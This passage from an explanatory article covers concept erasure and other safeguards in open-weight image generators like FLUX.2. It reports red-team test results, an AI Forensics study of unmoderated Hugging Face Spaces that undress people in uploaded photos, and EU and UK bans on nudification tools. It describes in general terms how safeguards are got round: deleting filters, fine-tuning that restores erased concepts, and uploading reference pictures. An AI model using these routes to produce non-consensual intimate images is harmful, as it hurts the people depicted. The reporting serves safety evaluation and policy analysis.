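| Filtering the training data | What the model learns | Stays in effect unless users train on new pictures |
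| Fine-tuning to suppress concepts | The weights | Stays in effect unless later training reverses it |
| Filters for prompts and images | Software around the model | Users can leave them out |
| Watermarks and origin labels | The finished image file | Users can leave them out |
| License terms | What users may legally do | Still apply, but someone has to enforce them |
| Monitoring and takedown requests | Which services and copies stay online | Can't recall copies people already have |

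Only the fine-tuning is concept erasure in the sense used here. The license for FLUX.2-dev requires anyone who runs the model to use filters or review images by hand, and the company may contact known deployers at random to check that they do. But the company released the two smallest models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license with no such condition. Those models belong to a series designed to run on people's own computers, where nobody else is likely to check the images.

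### What the tests showed

Black Forest Labs hired an outside company, Cinder, to test early, intermediate and final versions of its five open-weight models. The tests used about 3,800 prompts, some with pictures attached, and human labelers judged the results. Black Forest Labs reports that its fine-tuning reduced vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions. It also reports that its models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open-weight models, including ones that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance developed or funded.

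The labelers also recorded how a model avoided producing a prohibited image. A refusal built into the model's weights appeared as an ignored request, a cropped image, or an image with part of it obscured.

The reductions are large, but the company doesn't give the starting rates. If an early version produced a barred picture for 20% of the test prompts, a 77% reduction would leave 4.6%, and a 98% reduction would leave 0.4%. Someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 99% chance of at least one success at a rate of 4.6%, and a 33% chance at 0.4%. The smaller models, which people are most likely to run at home, had the fewest vulnerabilities, though a smaller model may also fail at some requests because it is less capable.

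Black Forest Labs doesn't disclose which concepts it suppressed, what the model learned to draw instead, which layers it changed or what pictures it used. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether its method resembles ESD, VisualErase or something unpublished. The company also doesn't report how the fine-tuning affected other images. It points out that its models still rank among the most capable, but a model could rank highly even if fine-tuning had damaged pictures closely related to the suppressed concepts.

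The tests used prompts and uploaded pictures, as an ordinary user would, but not the embedding or completion probes that researchers use to look for concepts a model avoids but still retains. Black Forest Labs also acknowledges that the evaluation could not directly measure resistance to later fine-tuning. It expects that getting around its safeguards will take more expertise, data and computing power than with other models. That expectation still needs testing, because harmless fine-tuning has reversed several published erasure methods. The model's Hugging Face page already lists 65 adapters and 26 fine-tuned versions.

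FLUX.2-dev can also copy a character, an object or a style from a reference picture without additional training. This limits what erasing a name could achieve, because a user who can't get a painter's style by typing the name could upload one of the paintings. The company describes its concept suppression only for sexual images, and it supplies filters for material that infringes copyright.

### FLUX 3

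Less is public about FLUX 3, which followed in July 2026. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Black Forest Labs' summary for FLUX 3, *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), describes the training set as more than a billion "safety-filtered" images. Earlier FLUX models generated some of the training data, and the company used such synthetic data partly for safety research. On illegal content, the summary mentions preprocessing, deduplication and filtering, and refers readers to a general policy.

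That is too little information to judge the filter, because it omits the miss rate, the cut-off and the number of pictures removed. The official form doesn't require these figures. It also covers only training data, so it has no place for test results like those for FLUX.2. According to *FLUX 3 Model Overview*, a community article on Hugging Face, the weights were private at launch and an open-weight version was to follow.

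### Closed services

A company that keeps its weights private can rely much more on filters. Customers use FLUX.2 [pro] through Black Forest Labs' servers, and the company checks text prompts, uploaded pictures and finished images with its own filters and others from suppliers such as Hive and Microsoft. Customers can adjust the filters for some categories, including gore, whereas an edit to the weights would be the same for every customer. Cinder's later tests suggested that standard moderation could remove nearly all of the vulnerabilities left after fine-tuning.

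A company can also carry filters over from one model to the next. According to the *ChatGPT Images 2.0* system card, OpenAI built the model's safeguards on the same foundations as the previous version's and added new ones. An edit to the weights would not carry over to a newly trained model. But closed services don't depend on filters alone. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* also describes filtering the training data and using classifiers to reduce harmful or explicit material.

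In autumn 2026, the security company White Circle found that newer image models from Google and OpenAI produced prohibited nude images more than twice as often as their predecessors, according to EURweb's *OpenAI, Google AI Image Tools Fail Nudity Safety Tests*. The tests covered whole services and did not establish the cause of the increase.

Filters can also miss many harmful images. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) switched off the external filters on five open models and had people judge 1,500 of the resulting images. Prompts for sexual content produced it in 47.6% of cases, and prompts for gore did so in 89.2%. The five included community versions fine-tuned on explicit pictures, so the figure for sexual content is probably higher than it would be for developers' own releases. The researchers also ran automated moderation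 tools on the images. Most of the images the tools flagged were harmful, but they missed many others.

### Image-editing tools on Hugging Face

People can use open-weight models without installing them, through tools that others have built. Hugging Face hosts about 1.5 million such tools, called Spaces, which run in a web browser. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates online platforms, examined them in the summer of 2026.

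For *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) collected up to 100 of the most-liked Hugging Face Spaces for each of 14 tasks and had a language model read the source code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% of these showed any sign of checking their outputs, and none checked prompts or uploaded pictures. Those that checked outputs mostly used the safety checker that came with Stable Diffusion.

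A review of a tool's code can't detect a safeguard in the model's weights, so the researchers also tested the models. They took nine models that powered the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces, gave each an AI-generated picture of a person, and asked it in plain words to undress the person. Seven of the nine complied. The researchers didn't try to get around safeguards, so those seven evidently had none that worked against even a simple request. The other two might still have complied with a different picture or wording. The researchers didn't compare models with and without suppressed concepts, so the test doesn't show how well erasure works.

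They also set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned only an error message. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests, and an AI model classified 73% of them as sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualize a person in an uploaded picture, and 6.7% targeted a minor. These percentages count requests rather than users, and someone who reworded a request after an error may have been counted more than once. The researchers deliberately kept no data that would identify repeat visitors.

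Only 3.6% of the requests involved a recognizable person. Erasure research usually tests celebrities, because the model knows their names and faces. There would be no name to erase for most of the people in these pictures, so a developer would have to suppress nudity or the model's ability to add it to an uploaded photograph.

Hugging Face's rules prohibit sexual images made without consent. An August update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that automatically finds Spaces capable of producing such images. AI Forensics believes that deploying such a system would substantially reduce the risks it documented.

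### What the law requires

In 2026 the European Union and the United Kingdom introduced bans on tools that undress people in images. Neither ban requires a developer to remove anything from a model's weights.

The EU ban comes from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the AI Act. It covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or that produce, without an identifiable person's explicit consent, realistic images of that person's intimate parts or of that person in sexually explicit activity. A provider may not put a system on the market if its intended purpose is to produce such material. The same applies if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that needs no "significant technical modification", and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably. Users break the rule only if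 they use a system to produce such material.

The regulation lets developers choose their safeguards. Its preamble mentions data cleaning and refusal training, which affect the weights, as well as filters and usage restrictions, which don't. It also says developers may still build models technically able to make such images, provided the safeguards match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

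For open-weight models, this could still favor changes to the weights. The safeguards must account for foreseeable ways around them that don't involve significant technical modification. Deleting a filter from downloaded code takes seconds, so a regulator might well consider a filter inadequate on its own. Restoring a suppressed concept by fine-tuning takes more work, but it's unclear how much work would count as significant modification.

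The ban also covers less than most experiments on erasing nudity target. It permits nude images that don't show an identifiable person, and images to which the person has consented. A developer could comply by erasing nudity altogether, but this would also remove much that the law allows. Erasing only the unlawful images is hardly possible, since a picture doesn't show whether the person in it consented.

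The EU ban took effect on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The Commission's draft guidelines on how the rules apply are open for comment until January 8, 2027.

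Since June 29, 2026, the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has made it an offence to make, adapt or supply a tool for creating fake intimate images of a person, with a maximum sentence of three years in prison. The Act's definition of a tool includes programs, services and "information in electronic form", which seems to cover model weights and adapters. Someone who fine-tunes a general model for this purpose could therefore commit the offence even if the original developer did not. The test is whether a reasonable person would think the defendant made or supplied the tool for that use.

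Defendants can avoid conviction by proving that they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool without the depicted person's consent. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* doesn't list those steps or mention training data, weights or filters. A separate section of the Act covers generators of child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. That section also makes possessing one an offence, but it had not come into force as of July 2026.

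Under the offence already in force, an online service that stores other people's files isn't liable for hosting one of these tools if it didn't know the tool was there and removed it promptly once it found out.
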